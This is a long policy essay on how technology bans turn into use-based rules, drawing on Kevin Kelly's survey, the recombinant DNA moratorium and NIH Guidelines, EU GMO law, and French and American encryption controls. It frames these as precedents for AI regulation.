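# Why bans on technologies tend to turn into rules about their uses

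## What counts as a ban, and the claim that bans do not last

Governments, and occasionally scientists acting on their own, have banned whole technologies they considered too dangerous, too disruptive or too poorly understood. Officials later replaced many of these bans with rules about who could use the technology, for what and how. Other bans have stood for decades. This history matters for policy on artificial intelligence because legislators have to choose between rules on AI systems themselves and rules on what people do with them, and people on both sides of the argument cite past bans.

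A *technology ban* is a rule that forbids making, having, exporting or using a technology as such, whatever the purpose. Massachusetts, for example, bans private individuals from buying, keeping or lighting fireworks, including sparklers. An *exemption* permits a named user, purpose or class of cases that a ban would otherwise forbid. Professional crews in Massachusetts can get one to put on Fourth of July displays. A *moratorium* is a ban declared to be temporary, usually until someone has assessed the risks or written rules. A town council declares a moratorium when it stops approving new holiday lets for a year while it redraws its zoning plan.

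A *use-based rule* allows the technology but restricts particular purposes, users, places or ways of using it. Most countries, for example, let anyone own a mobile phone but fine people who hold one while driving. A *licence* is permission, such as a driving licence, that an authority gives in advance to people who meet its conditions. Licensing is a use-based rule when the technology is legal and anyone who qualifies can expect to get a licence, because it restricts who may use the technology. The lightest control is *liability after harm*. For example, nobody needs permission to keep a dog, but an owner whose dog bites someone pays for the injury.

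These categories overlap. A ban with one exemption is still a ban, but a ban with forty exemptions that officials routinely grant is hard to tell from a licensing system, and it can reach that state without any legislature voting to lift it. As a rough test, a person whose case nobody foresaw when writing the rules may go ahead under a use-based rule but not under a ban.

### Decay, repeal and bans that nobody enforces

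*Decay* here means that use-based rules replace a technology ban. The term is neutral, so a moratorium that ends in careful rules has decayed even if that was its purpose. Decay differs from repeal, in which legislators remove the ban without replacing it, and from a ban that remains law but that people ignore.

American alcohol law supplies examples of each. By 1855 twelve states had followed Maine into total prohibition, according to a short history from Oxford University Press (2011). Violent opposition, including the Lager Beer Riots in Chicago, led to repeal in 1856, while some other states kept their laws but chose not to enforce them. The Eighteenth Amendment later prohibited the production and sale of alcohol nationally, and the Twenty-First repealed it in December 1933, after only thirteen years (Oxford University Press, 2011). At the federal level this was mostly plain repeal, but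 most states replaced prohibition with licences for sellers, minimum ages and closing hours, so state law is an example of decay. There had also been exemptions all along. Under the Volstead Act, the statute that put Prohibition into effect, congregations could have sacramental wine and a patient with a doctor's prescription could buy a pint of hard liquor every ten days, according to FEE, an American free-market foundation critical of Prohibition.

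How long a ban lasted can depend on whether one dates its end to the formal repeal, to when enforcement broke down, or to when exemptions covered most of what it prohibited.

### Kevin Kelly's survey

The strongest general statement that bans do not last comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. He made the argument in *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), a post on his blog The Technium, and at greater length in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010).

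Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last 1,000 years. He counted a case only if a culture, religious group or nation had officially prohibited a specific technology, and excluded bans by individuals or small localities. In the book he adds that he left out technologies that people had merely ignored rather than deliberately given up. He found about 40 cases. His examples of things that some society has banned on a wide scale include crossbows, guns, nuclear bombs, automobiles, bathtubs, blood transfusions, vaccines, television and the internet.

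Kelly counts only forty cases in a thousand years and concludes that societies adopt new technologies by default and seldom manage to refuse one. He argues that most bans last little longer than the technology would have taken to become obsolete. A handful lasted for centuries, in times when technology also took centuries to change. Ming China gave up its exploration ships for three centuries, and Italy prohibited silk spinning for two. The guild of scribes in Paris held off printing for only 20 years. Kelly writes that "as technology accelerates, so does the brevity of prohibition," and his plot of each ban's length against the year it began shows bans getting shorter towards the present.

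He also points out that a ban in one place does little to stop a technology elsewhere. Officials in Florence forbade their bankers to use Arabic numerals in 1299, but the rest of Italy adopted them eagerly. When he wrote the book, the only worldwide renunciation that seemed to him to be working was the cut in nuclear stockpiles from 65,000 weapons in 1986 to 20,000. He concludes that, in general, prohibitions "are in effect postponements".

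Kelly allows that some people, such as the Amish, find the delay from a ban useful, and that bans meant to protect a livelihood can work for a time. He also grants that it is much harder to judge whether a ban is effective while it is in force. He advises finding a better use for a troublesome technology. Farmers who sprayed the insecticide DDT on cotton fields by the ton caused an ecological disaster, he writes, but the same chemical on the inside walls of houses saved people from malaria. In the terms used above, he recommends skipping the ban and going straight to a use-based rule.

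The book's larger thesis is that technology as a whole has something like wants of its own. A reviewer in American Scientist (2011) thought historians of technology would reject this almost unanimously, but the survey does not depend on it and can be checked separately.

### What Kelly counted

When Kelly introduces the idea of prohibition, he includes heavy taxes and laws that confine an invention to "narrow purposes". Such laws are rules about use. If his 40 cases include them, his survey cannot detect a ban turning into a rule about use, because it would still count as a prohibition.

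Two of Kelly's best examples also look different on closer inspection. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, re-examined both in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of weapons limits. Pope Innocent II's decree of 1139, which Kelly treats as a 50-year ban on the crossbow, forbade crossbowmen to use their weapon against Christians, so it was a rule about targets. Scharre and Lamberth agree that it was a total failure, and crossbows were in widespread use within decades.

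The Japanese gun ban, which Kelly says lasted a century in the blog post and three centuries in the book, was legally a licensing system, not a ban. From 1607 the Tokugawa government made gunsmiths move to one city, required official authorisation for every gun, and approved almost no orders except its own. Two years later it began paying the gunsmiths a salary whether or not they made guns. Production fell to a few hundred guns a year for about 250 years. This licensing restrained people far more than the Pope's decree did, so classifying controls by their wording alone would miss how restrictive it was.

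### Why later bans look shorter

The chart has a more serious flaw, which would remain even if every case in it were sound. Kelly published it in 2006 and says he included only prohibitions that had ended. A ban that began in 1600 could therefore appear with any duration up to 406 years, but one that began in 1990 could appear only if it had lasted 16 years or less. The maximum falls by one year for each later starting year, and long modern bans are missing because they had not ended.

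A made-up case gives an idea of how large the effect is. Suppose that every ban since the Middle Ages has had the same chance of ending in any given year, and that bans last 50 years on average. Bans that began *a* years before 2006 and had ended by then would have lasted, on average, 50 − *a* / (e^(*a*/50) − 1) years. The table gives the result for five starting dates.

| Ban begun in | Longest duration a 2006 chart could contain | Share of such bans that have ended by 2006 | Average duration of the ended bans |
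|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 406 years | almost 100% | 50 years |
| 1800 | 206 years | 98% | 47 years |
| 1900 | 106 years | 88% | 36 years |
| 1950 | 56 years | 67% | 23 years |
| 1990 | 16 years | 27% | 8 years |

A plot of the last column would make bans appear to get shorter, from 50 years to 8, even if their actual length were not falling.

Statisticians call this right truncation, and it is common in epidemic data. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) uses the example of people who fell ill with COVID-19 and had died of it by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March is in that sample only if they died within 16 days. For someone who fell ill on 31 March, the limit is 5 days. The later patients will seem to have died faster even if the disease killed at the same speed throughout. Some corrections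 exist, but finished cases can't be used to estimate the share of cases that outlast the longest window of observation. For bans begun since 1950, nobody could have learned from Kelly's chart how many would last more than 56 years.

Kelly discusses the United States' 1972 ban on DDT, for example, but it was still in force in 2006, so it was not on the chart. The early averages are probably distorted too. A medieval ban that lasted three years was less likely to leave a record than one that lasted two centuries, and missing short bans would push those averages up.

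Kelly may be right that bans are getting shorter, but his chart would slope downwards either way, so it is not evidence for the trend.

### What a fair test would count

A fair test would start with a list of bans by the year they began, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Bans still in force would stay on the list, with their current ages recorded as minimum durations. The researcher would fix one definition of a ban in advance, keep rules about use separate, and record whether each ban ended by repeal, by decay, through neglect, or because nobody wanted the technology any more. The result would be the share of bans still in force after 10, 20 or 50 years, for each period of history. This would also make the claim about postponement testable. No ban could refute Kelly's version of the claim, because any ban still in force might end tomorrow.

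I know of no such list. The closest thing is the table of historical arms control in Scharre and Lamberth's study, which includes limits still in force. It has 44 entries, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They rate 24 as successful, some with qualifications, and six as failures. Another three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, and the remaining eight had mixed or unknown results. One of the successes, the New START treaty capping American and Russian nuclear arsenals, has since expired, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Even so, 24 successes out of 44 do not support the claim that bans are futile.

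Scharre and Lamberth judged whether states held back, not how long a rule lasted. They looked only at weapons, and many of their entries cap numbers or restrict use rather than impose a ban. Their results therefore do not give a survival rate for technology bans.

*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks specifically for cases of restraint. It includes vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which regulators and ethics boards have held back since 1974, and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. All of these entries run "to present", so a chart of finished bans would omit them. But several are not bans. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that geoengineering is not explicitly illegal, and that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even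 research on it. That essay finds that most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, and concludes that bans on frightening technologies "sometimes work", given a concerted effort.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is because technologies that nobody built are mostly forgotten. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he describes English investors who avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Maas counted about 160 candidate cases. That is four times Kelly's figure, but the two counts measure different things, since Maas includes delays and projects that governments dropped over cost or infighting.

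Kelly's chart leaves out the bans that held, and AI Impacts' list leaves out the ones that failed. The eight cases below include both, but they cannot be used to estimate how often bans decay either, because they were chosen with their outcomes already known. Recombinant DNA, encryption and drones are the cases people usually cite for the pattern. Facial recognition and the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models come from AI. The other three are limits that have largely held: those on chemical, biological and blinding laser weapons, on ozone-depleting chemicals, and on human cloning and heritable genome editing. The cases are useful for comparing a ban that decayed with one that held, and for seeing how the two differed before anyone knew the outcome.

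## Recombinant DNA: from the 1974 moratorium to review by type of experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In a typical experiment, a researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its main chromosome. She cuts the DNA of another organism, such as a frog, in the same way, so that the ends fit. When she mixes the two, some plasmids close up with a piece of frog DNA inside. She puts these plasmids back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. If the piece contains a working gene, the bacteria may also make the protein it codes for. Talbot, an official of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, writes in his history, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*,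 that researchers had made insulin, growth hormone and interferon this way by 1983. He adds that the foreign DNA is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's total.

The worry was about the bacterium. Most researchers used *Escherichia coli*, and strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*. Pollack feared that the bacteria might give people cancer. He and a colleague drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature*, but they never sent it, because they thought the laboratory's director, James Watson, might retaliate, as Pollack and Cobb (2022) recount in *Are there any good experiments that should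 not be done?*

Scientists raised the question publicly two years later. At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described how researchers had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences. The conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned the Academy that such hybrids might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked it to set up a study group that could recommend guidelines.

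### The letter of July 1974

The Academy gave the job to Berg, whose own experiment had alarmed Pollack. His committee published its answer in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading:

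- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself inside cells.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" also advised scientists to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, because many animal cells contain sequences like those of tumour viruses. It asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international conference. It acknowledged that its recommendations were based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and would delay some worthwhile research.

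The request was not legally binding, and many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Some Europeans suspected a trick. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop" by asking everyone else to stop now that they had their own first results.

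The letter's signatories declared a moratorium on what this report counts as two uses of recombinant DNA technology, and nobody at this stage had banned the technology itself. The National Library's history describes the letter more broadly, as a request for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and people often remember it that way. But a laboratory could still put frog genes into bacteria if it first considered whether to do so.

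### Asilomar

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead, as long as researchers matched containment to the estimated risk.

The organisers described four levels of containment. For minimal-risk work, ordinary hospital laboratory habits were enough, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. Low-risk work also required safety cabinets for procedures that produce aerosols, and researchers could no longer pipette by mouth. Moderate-risk work required gloves and a room kept at low pressure so that air flowed in. High-risk work required airlocks, showers and treatment of all waste. The participants also agreed to develop bacteria and plasmids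 too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and they regarded these biological barriers as the most important protection.

They had very little data for assigning experiments to levels. The organisers wrote that their estimates would be intuitive at first and that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected. They also noted that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive and infect people, and would need help from researchers who did.

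The moratorium largely ended after seven months, as planned. Scientists could again work with animal viruses, in moderate-risk laboratories and with weakened bacteria. They could extend the antibiotic resistance of known human pathogens under moderate or high containment. Experiments with toxin genes stayed on hold. To these the participants added experiments with DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make something harmful.

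### The 1976 Guidelines and the six prohibited classes

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee spent most of 1975 turning the Asilomar statement into rules. When the agency released the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976, it noted that Asilomar "would have permitted research under less strict conditions" (NIH, 1976).

The Guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment for work with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. EK1 was ordinary K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses. EK2 was a strain so weakened that the foreign DNA had less than one chance in 100 million of surviving outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals.

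Most experiments required a pair of containment levels. Cloning random fragments of bird DNA required P3 and EK2, while cloning random fragments of primate DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval by January 1977, so researchers could do the primate experiments only at the few P4 laboratories. Those without access to one were effectively barred from work that the guidelines permitted.

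The drafters thought no containment was good enough for six classes of experiment, because the consequences of a failure would be too serious. The table lists these classes beside the earlier requests.

| Class of experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Asilomar, February 1975 | NIH Guidelines, June 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA from disease organisms and tumour viruses | Deferred for all animal viruses | Deferred for the most dangerous organisms; other animal viruses allowed with containment | Prohibited for the top three of five federal hazard classes (yellow fever virus, for example) and for moderate-risk tumour viruses |
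| Genes for toxins | Deferred where the bacteria did not already make the toxin | Deferred | Prohibited for very strong toxins, such as botulinum toxin and snake venom |
| Drug resistance | Deferred where the bacteria did not already have it | Allowed under moderate or high containment | Prohibited where the microbe does not acquire it naturally and it could undermine a treatment |
| More than 10 litres of culture that makes a harmful product | Not mentioned | Deferred | Prohibited, but the advisory committee could make exceptions |
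| Plant diseases made more virulent or able to infect more species | Not mentioned | Not on the deferred list | Prohibited |
| Deliberate release into the environment | Not mentioned | Not on the deferred list | Prohibited |

The list was longer than Asilomar's, and it restored the hold on drug-resistance experiments. Singer describes the six classes as experiments to be "deferred", so these prohibitions too were supposed to be temporary. Britain's rules, published the same year, prohibited nothing. A national body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, judged proposals case by case.

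### Why the first version froze

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the Guidelines, calls the next thirty months an "unprecedented curtailment of experimentation in biology". He writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the text clearly needed revising within six months. The drafters had promised frequent revision but set no procedure for it. They had also given officials no discretion to interpret the rules or make small changes, and scientists needed NIH's approval for every change to an ongoing project. Fredrickson explains that NIH had wanted to avoid regulatory agencies' formal procedures so that it could adapt quickly to new findings.

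This backfired because, with no agreed procedure, critics could challenge any procedure NIH used, and due process became their main objection. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. NIH issued the Guidelines before finishing its study, which took until October 1977. In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another plaintiff sued to stop an experiment designed to measure the risks, and lost in March 1978.

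The advisory committee began drafting a revision in January 1977. NIH published the draft that September, held a two-day hearing in December, and published another draft in July 1978. After one more hearing and 170 letters of comment, the new text took effect on 2 January 1979.

Fredrickson also thinks the wrong people wrote the first one. He says molecular biologists drafted it and "especially lacking had been the counsel of experts on infections", who understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. He adds that the drafters should have thought harder about the prohibitions and about viral DNA. He also blames the scientists for refusing nearly all control by their own universities. They trusted officials at NIH headquarters in Bethesda more than local committees, and then found the officials slow.

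The December 1978 text added the missing procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director then decided. NIH could even use this procedure to abolish the rules. It then revised them about every three months.

The committee grew from 14 seats, all for scientists, to 25. At least six had to go to people who knew about law, public attitudes, the environment or related fields. Each institution's biosafety committee had to include two outsiders to represent the surrounding community.

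### Cambridge and Congress

The NIH Guidelines applied only to research that NIH paid for. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own grantees, and most companies complied voluntarily. Some politicians thought this was too little.

Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a newspaper that Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. The city council held its first hearing on the day NIH released the Guidelines, and in July 1976 voted for a six-month moratorium. Talbot says the moratorium covered P3 and P4 work. Leber (2025) says it covered all recombinant DNA experiments, in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a German study of how historians have told the story. The council appointed a review board of citizens, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended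 letting the research proceed under the NIH rules plus a few additional safeguards. In February the council passed an ordinance to that effect, which Leber calls the first American law on recombinant DNA.

After about seven months, Cambridge replaced its moratorium with a use-based rule that made the NIH Guidelines compulsory within the city. Princeton, Berkeley and several other places followed. By the time Harvard finished its laboratory, NIH had relaxed the Guidelines so much that nobody ever used the laboratory for P3 work. Leber argues that historians and activists have exaggerated how revolutionary the episode was.

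Proposals in Congress went further. Fredrickson counts 12 bills in the 95th Congress of 1977–78, and Talbot counts 16 in 1977 alone. According to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, they ranged from licences for researchers and laboratories to a total moratorium until someone had assessed the risks. A total moratorium would have been a full ban on the technology. Legislators disagreed over whether federal law should override stricter local rules, and scientists' organisations lobbied hard against the bills. Two bills cleared their committees, but neither chamber voted on any of them. A milder bill in 1980 would only have required researchers outside the NIH rules to notify the government of their work, and it also failed.

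### From prohibition to review

NIH first relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, when it exempted the experiments it considered least hazardous and lowered the containment for most others. Experiments on the prohibited list stayed prohibited, and the list remained in place through the three changes that followed. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment for some work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, and let many K-12 researchers notify only their own institution's biosafety committee. In November 1980 it reduced the requirements for additional hosts and simplified notification again. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research, along with work in a few other hosts.

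In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties but keeping the prohibitions. A working group disagreed about making the rules voluntary. In December the advisory committee published its own voluntary version, which dropped the prohibitions and only advised scientists against cloning toxin genes or giving microbes new drug resistance.

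Three days later NIH published an alternative from Susan Gottesman, who had chaired the working group. Her version kept the rules binding on any institution that received NIH money and required advance review of certain experiments. The committee chose it 17 to 3 in February 1982, and it replaced the old text on 21 April.

That revision lifted the prohibitions. A researcher who wanted to clone a gene for one of the strongest toxins, release an altered organism outdoors or give a microbe a new drug resistance now needed approval from NIH as well as from the local committee. The contents page of a later edition (NIH, 1994) still groups experiments by whose approval they need. In 2009, 35 years after Berg's committee asked colleagues not to do drug-resistance experiments, NIH was still adjusting the test for which of them had to go to its director.

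In June 1982 the advisory committee considered adding a prohibition on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It decided against this because the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work. That treaty had come into effect a month after the Asilomar meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

### Evidence and self-interest

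On a generous reading, NIH relaxed the rules because the estimates of risk fell. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 is harmless and that inserting foreign DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. In January 1978 virologists meeting at Ascot in England concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less dangerous. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, then tested this with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. None of the recombinant molecules infected mouse cells as well as the virus's own DNA did, and most did much worse. In 1983 Talbot wrote that a decade of experiments and millions of clones had produced no demonstrated harm. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* says that laboratory research had proved generally safe by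 1982.

Critics thought the scientists were regulating themselves too leniently. When NIH took comments on its draft rules in 1976, committee member Roy Curtiss warned that the drafters might appear to have a vested interest because they did these experiments themselves. He suggested consulting a wider group. NIH nevertheless issued rules along the lines the experts wanted, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the agency conceded that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

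Competition between countries also pushed toward looser rules. In February 1976, before it had run any risk experiments, EMBO's committee on recombinant DNA decided that the coming NIH rules were "the upper limit of stringency necessary". France then allowed an experiment with adenovirus, a common cause of colds, in a P3 laboratory when American rules required the stricter P4. EMBO's representative told an NIH hearing in December 1977 that the American rules were too strict, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing work still barred in the United States. The Ascot workshop followed within weeks. Cassata and de Chadarevian conclude that EMBO used this rivalry as political leverage.

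The order of events helps to decide between these accounts. The evidence on K-12 came before the rule changes, as the Falmouth workshop met eighteen months before the first relaxation and four years before the full exemption. But NIH lowered containment for viral DNA in December 1978 on the strength of expert opinion at Ascot that nobody had yet tested. That opinion turned out to be right, though EMBO's committee could not cite the polyoma results until February 1980.

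Light self-regulation explains the later pressure for speed better than the early years. It doesn't explain the early years well because the same scientists had stopped their own work without evidence of harm, accepted rules stricter than Asilomar's and lived with them for thirty months. Leber quotes a related objection that the historian Charles Weiner made in 1979. Some biologists were saying that they had acted politically when they raised the alarm and were acting scientifically now that they played down the risks. Weiner thought the public would find this self-serving.

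The safety record comes from the experiments that the rules allowed, most of them with K-12, so it is good evidence that NIH was right to exempt those. It is much weaker evidence that experiments with strong toxins or new drug resistance are safe, because few people had tried them, and NIH kept its own review for these.

### Rules on products and rules on techniques

Outdoor releases showed the limits of rules made by a funding agency. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria that University of California scientists had altered to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because NIH had not properly studied the test's environmental effects. Companies, meanwhile, were developing products without NIH money, so its rules did not bind them.

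In June 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which created no new statute for genetic engineering. The Food and Drug Administration would review engineered drugs and foods, the Environmental Protection Agency would review pesticides and microbes, and the Department of Agriculture would review crops and livestock, mostly under laws they already enforced. The principle was to regulate products by their characteristics and uses, not by how they were made. The Department of Agriculture did not fully follow it, and claimed authority over many engineered plants because of how they were made, with DNA from a plant pest.

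The European Community took the opposite course in 1990 with laws specific to genetically modified organisms. The directive that has governed their release since 2001 covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Selling one requires an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The directive exempts plants bred by the older method of exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, even though this changes many genes at random. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption does not cover newer methods of gene editing, so two plants with the same mutation can fall under different rules.

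This is formally a licensing system, but the EU has approved very few crops for planting, and farmers there grow only one, an insect-resistant maize. Since 2015 member states have also been allowed to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than a dozen have done so. Governments here added bans to a rule about uses, the reverse of the usual pattern.

In July 2023 the European Commission proposed loosening the law on genetically modified organisms for plants made with what it calls new genomic techniques, which include gene editing. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, which both institutions then had to adopt formally. Plants whose changes could also have come from conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the law's rules, but the exemption would not cover plants engineered to tolerate herbicides,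 however small the change.

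## Encryption: the French ban and the American export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The law on encryption came to depend on the length of that key, whereas European law on engineered plants depends on how the plant was made. On a computer the key is a string of *bits*, each a 0 or a 1. An eavesdropper who knows the scrambling method but not the key can try every possible key until one gives readable text. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, from 8 for a 3-bit key to 16 for a 4-bit key, so a longer key takes longer to find.

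For most of the twentieth century, soldiers, diplomats and spies were almost the only people who used strong encryption, and few objected when governments treated it as military equipment. Then banks, software companies and ordinary computer users began to want it, while police and intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading the messages they intercepted. France restricted encryption inside the country, while the United States let its residents use any encryption but restricted exports. Both governments gave up the core of these policies between January 1999 and January 2000.

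### France: from permission to encrypt to orders to decrypt

A French decree-law of April 1939 treated encryption equipment as war material. Private and professional use was illegal unless the government made an exception, as the lawyer Barel (2007) explains in *Confidentialité et cryptographie en entreprise*. The telecommunications law of 29 December 1990 made the rules depend on the purpose. People who used encryption only to prove who had sent a message, or that nobody had altered it, had to declare this to the government first. To keep a message secret, they needed the Prime Minister's authorisation. Anyone who exported encryption or supplied an encryption service without authorisation risked a fine of up to 500,000 francs and three months in prison, according to the English translation that Uszynski (1994) posted in *Laws Outside the U.S.*

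The SCSSI, the office that handled applications, kept its criteria secret. In *Pour la libéralisation du chiffrement en France*, an article for *Le Monde*, the network engineer Bortzmeyer (1995) argued that the office seemed to approve only systems weak enough for a well-equipped eavesdropper to break. That ruled out PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a strong program that its author had offered as a free download in 1991. France therefore had a technology ban with exemptions, since a small firm that wanted private email needed an official's approval first. Bortzmeyer later added that people had ignored the law for years and that government departments exchanged PGP messages themselves, but he still thought the threat of prosecution discouraged people from using encryption.

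A law of 26 July 1996 relaxed the ban. It freed encryption that only identified a sender or protected a message from alteration. People could keep messages secret with keys of up to 40 bits, although suppliers still had to declare such products. Under a system called *key escrow* or *key recovery*, anyone using a longer key had to lodge a copy with a *trusted third party*, an approved organisation that would give the key to the police or security services when they were entitled to it. Barel counts six legal regimes under the law, depending on what the encryption did, what the person wanted to do with it and how long the key was. The government published the first decrees putting the law into effect only in early 1998.

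The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that its approach would keep computer networks from becoming lawless zones and that Britain was planning something similar. But the French telecoms regulator complained that nobody had studied whether a trusted third party could survive as a business. In 1998 the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on law, called the scheme very burdensome for companies. It suggested that France could instead let people keep their own keys but severely punish anyone who refused to surrender them to a court or the security services. Barincou (2022), a judge at France's highest criminal court, recounts this in *Rapport de M. Barincou, conseiller*. In November 1998 the deputy Martin-Lalande told the government in *Question écrite n° 21359* that the paperwork for weak encryption was as heavy as before and that much of the market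 seemed to ignore the rules.

On 19 January 1999 the Prime Minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that France would abandon the 1996 system, which he said severely restricted encryption without helping the authorities to fight crime effectively (text circulated by Young, 1999, as *France Allows 128 Bit Crypto*). He promised complete freedom to use encryption, an end to compulsory escrow, and criminal penalties for people who refused to give a court the readable version of an encrypted document. Until parliament could change the law, his government raised the key length that people could use freely from 40 bits to 128. Jospin had previously promised only 56 bits, according to the deputy de Chazeaux in *Question écrite n° 12115*.

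The government gave mostly commercial reasons. According to *French Government Keen to Promote the Development of Internet in France* (Blocman, 1999), it said that the old system risked isolating France from its main partners and that it wanted to remove obstacles to electronic trade immediately. The finance minister, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, told the Assemblée nationale the next day that France had to join the leading countries in electronic commerce.

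Parliament enacted the penalty before the freedom to use encryption. The government had put both into a bill on the information society in June 2001, but parliament never debated it. After the attacks of 11 September, the government moved the penalty into a security bill, which parliament passed that November. The offence was due to expire at the end of 2003, but parliament made it permanent in March 2003. The statute declaring that anyone may use encryption freely came only in June 2004. Until then, Barel writes, keys longer than 128 bits still required either authorisation or escrow.

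The offence applies to anyone who knows the key to encryption that may have been used to prepare or commit a crime and who refuses to give the key to judicial authorities or use it for them. It carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €270,000, or five years and €450,000 if cooperation would have prevented a crime or limited its effects. In May 2018, police arrested a man for drug offences and found two iPhones in his car, but he refused to give them the passcodes. Two courts acquitted him of the encryption offence because they did not consider a passcode to be a decryption key. In 2020 the highest criminal court overturned the acquittal, ruling that a passcode is a decryption key if it makes encrypted contents readable. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, had already upheld the offence in 2018, rejecting the objection that it forces suspects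 to incriminate themselves.

France thus replaced a ban on encrypting without permission with a rule about conduct during an investigation. A company must still send the government a technical file before it supplies or imports a product that keeps messages secret. Barel says this file is as detailed as the one once required for an authorisation. According to Magnin (2023), in *Regulation on cryptographic products*, this declaration procedure still meets a need of the state. Suppliers of encryption services must also give intelligence officers the keys within 72 hours of a lawful request.

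### The United States: from munitions to a license exception

The United States never restricted the use of encryption at home. But it put virtually all encryption on the Munitions List, next to weapons, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. *Encryption Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress last updated in January 2001, explains that showing encryption software to a foreigner counted as an export, so a cryptographer could break the law by discussing new work at an American conference or posting it online. Companies also disliked making one version of a product for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else, so the export rules held down the strength of encryption inside the United States too.

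By the early 1990s the State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. It also allowed exports of some software with 56-bit keys to banks and foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The 56-bit method was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted for its own unclassified data in the 1970s. IBM had designed it with a 128-bit key, then shortened the key after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's eavesdropping agency. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could break.

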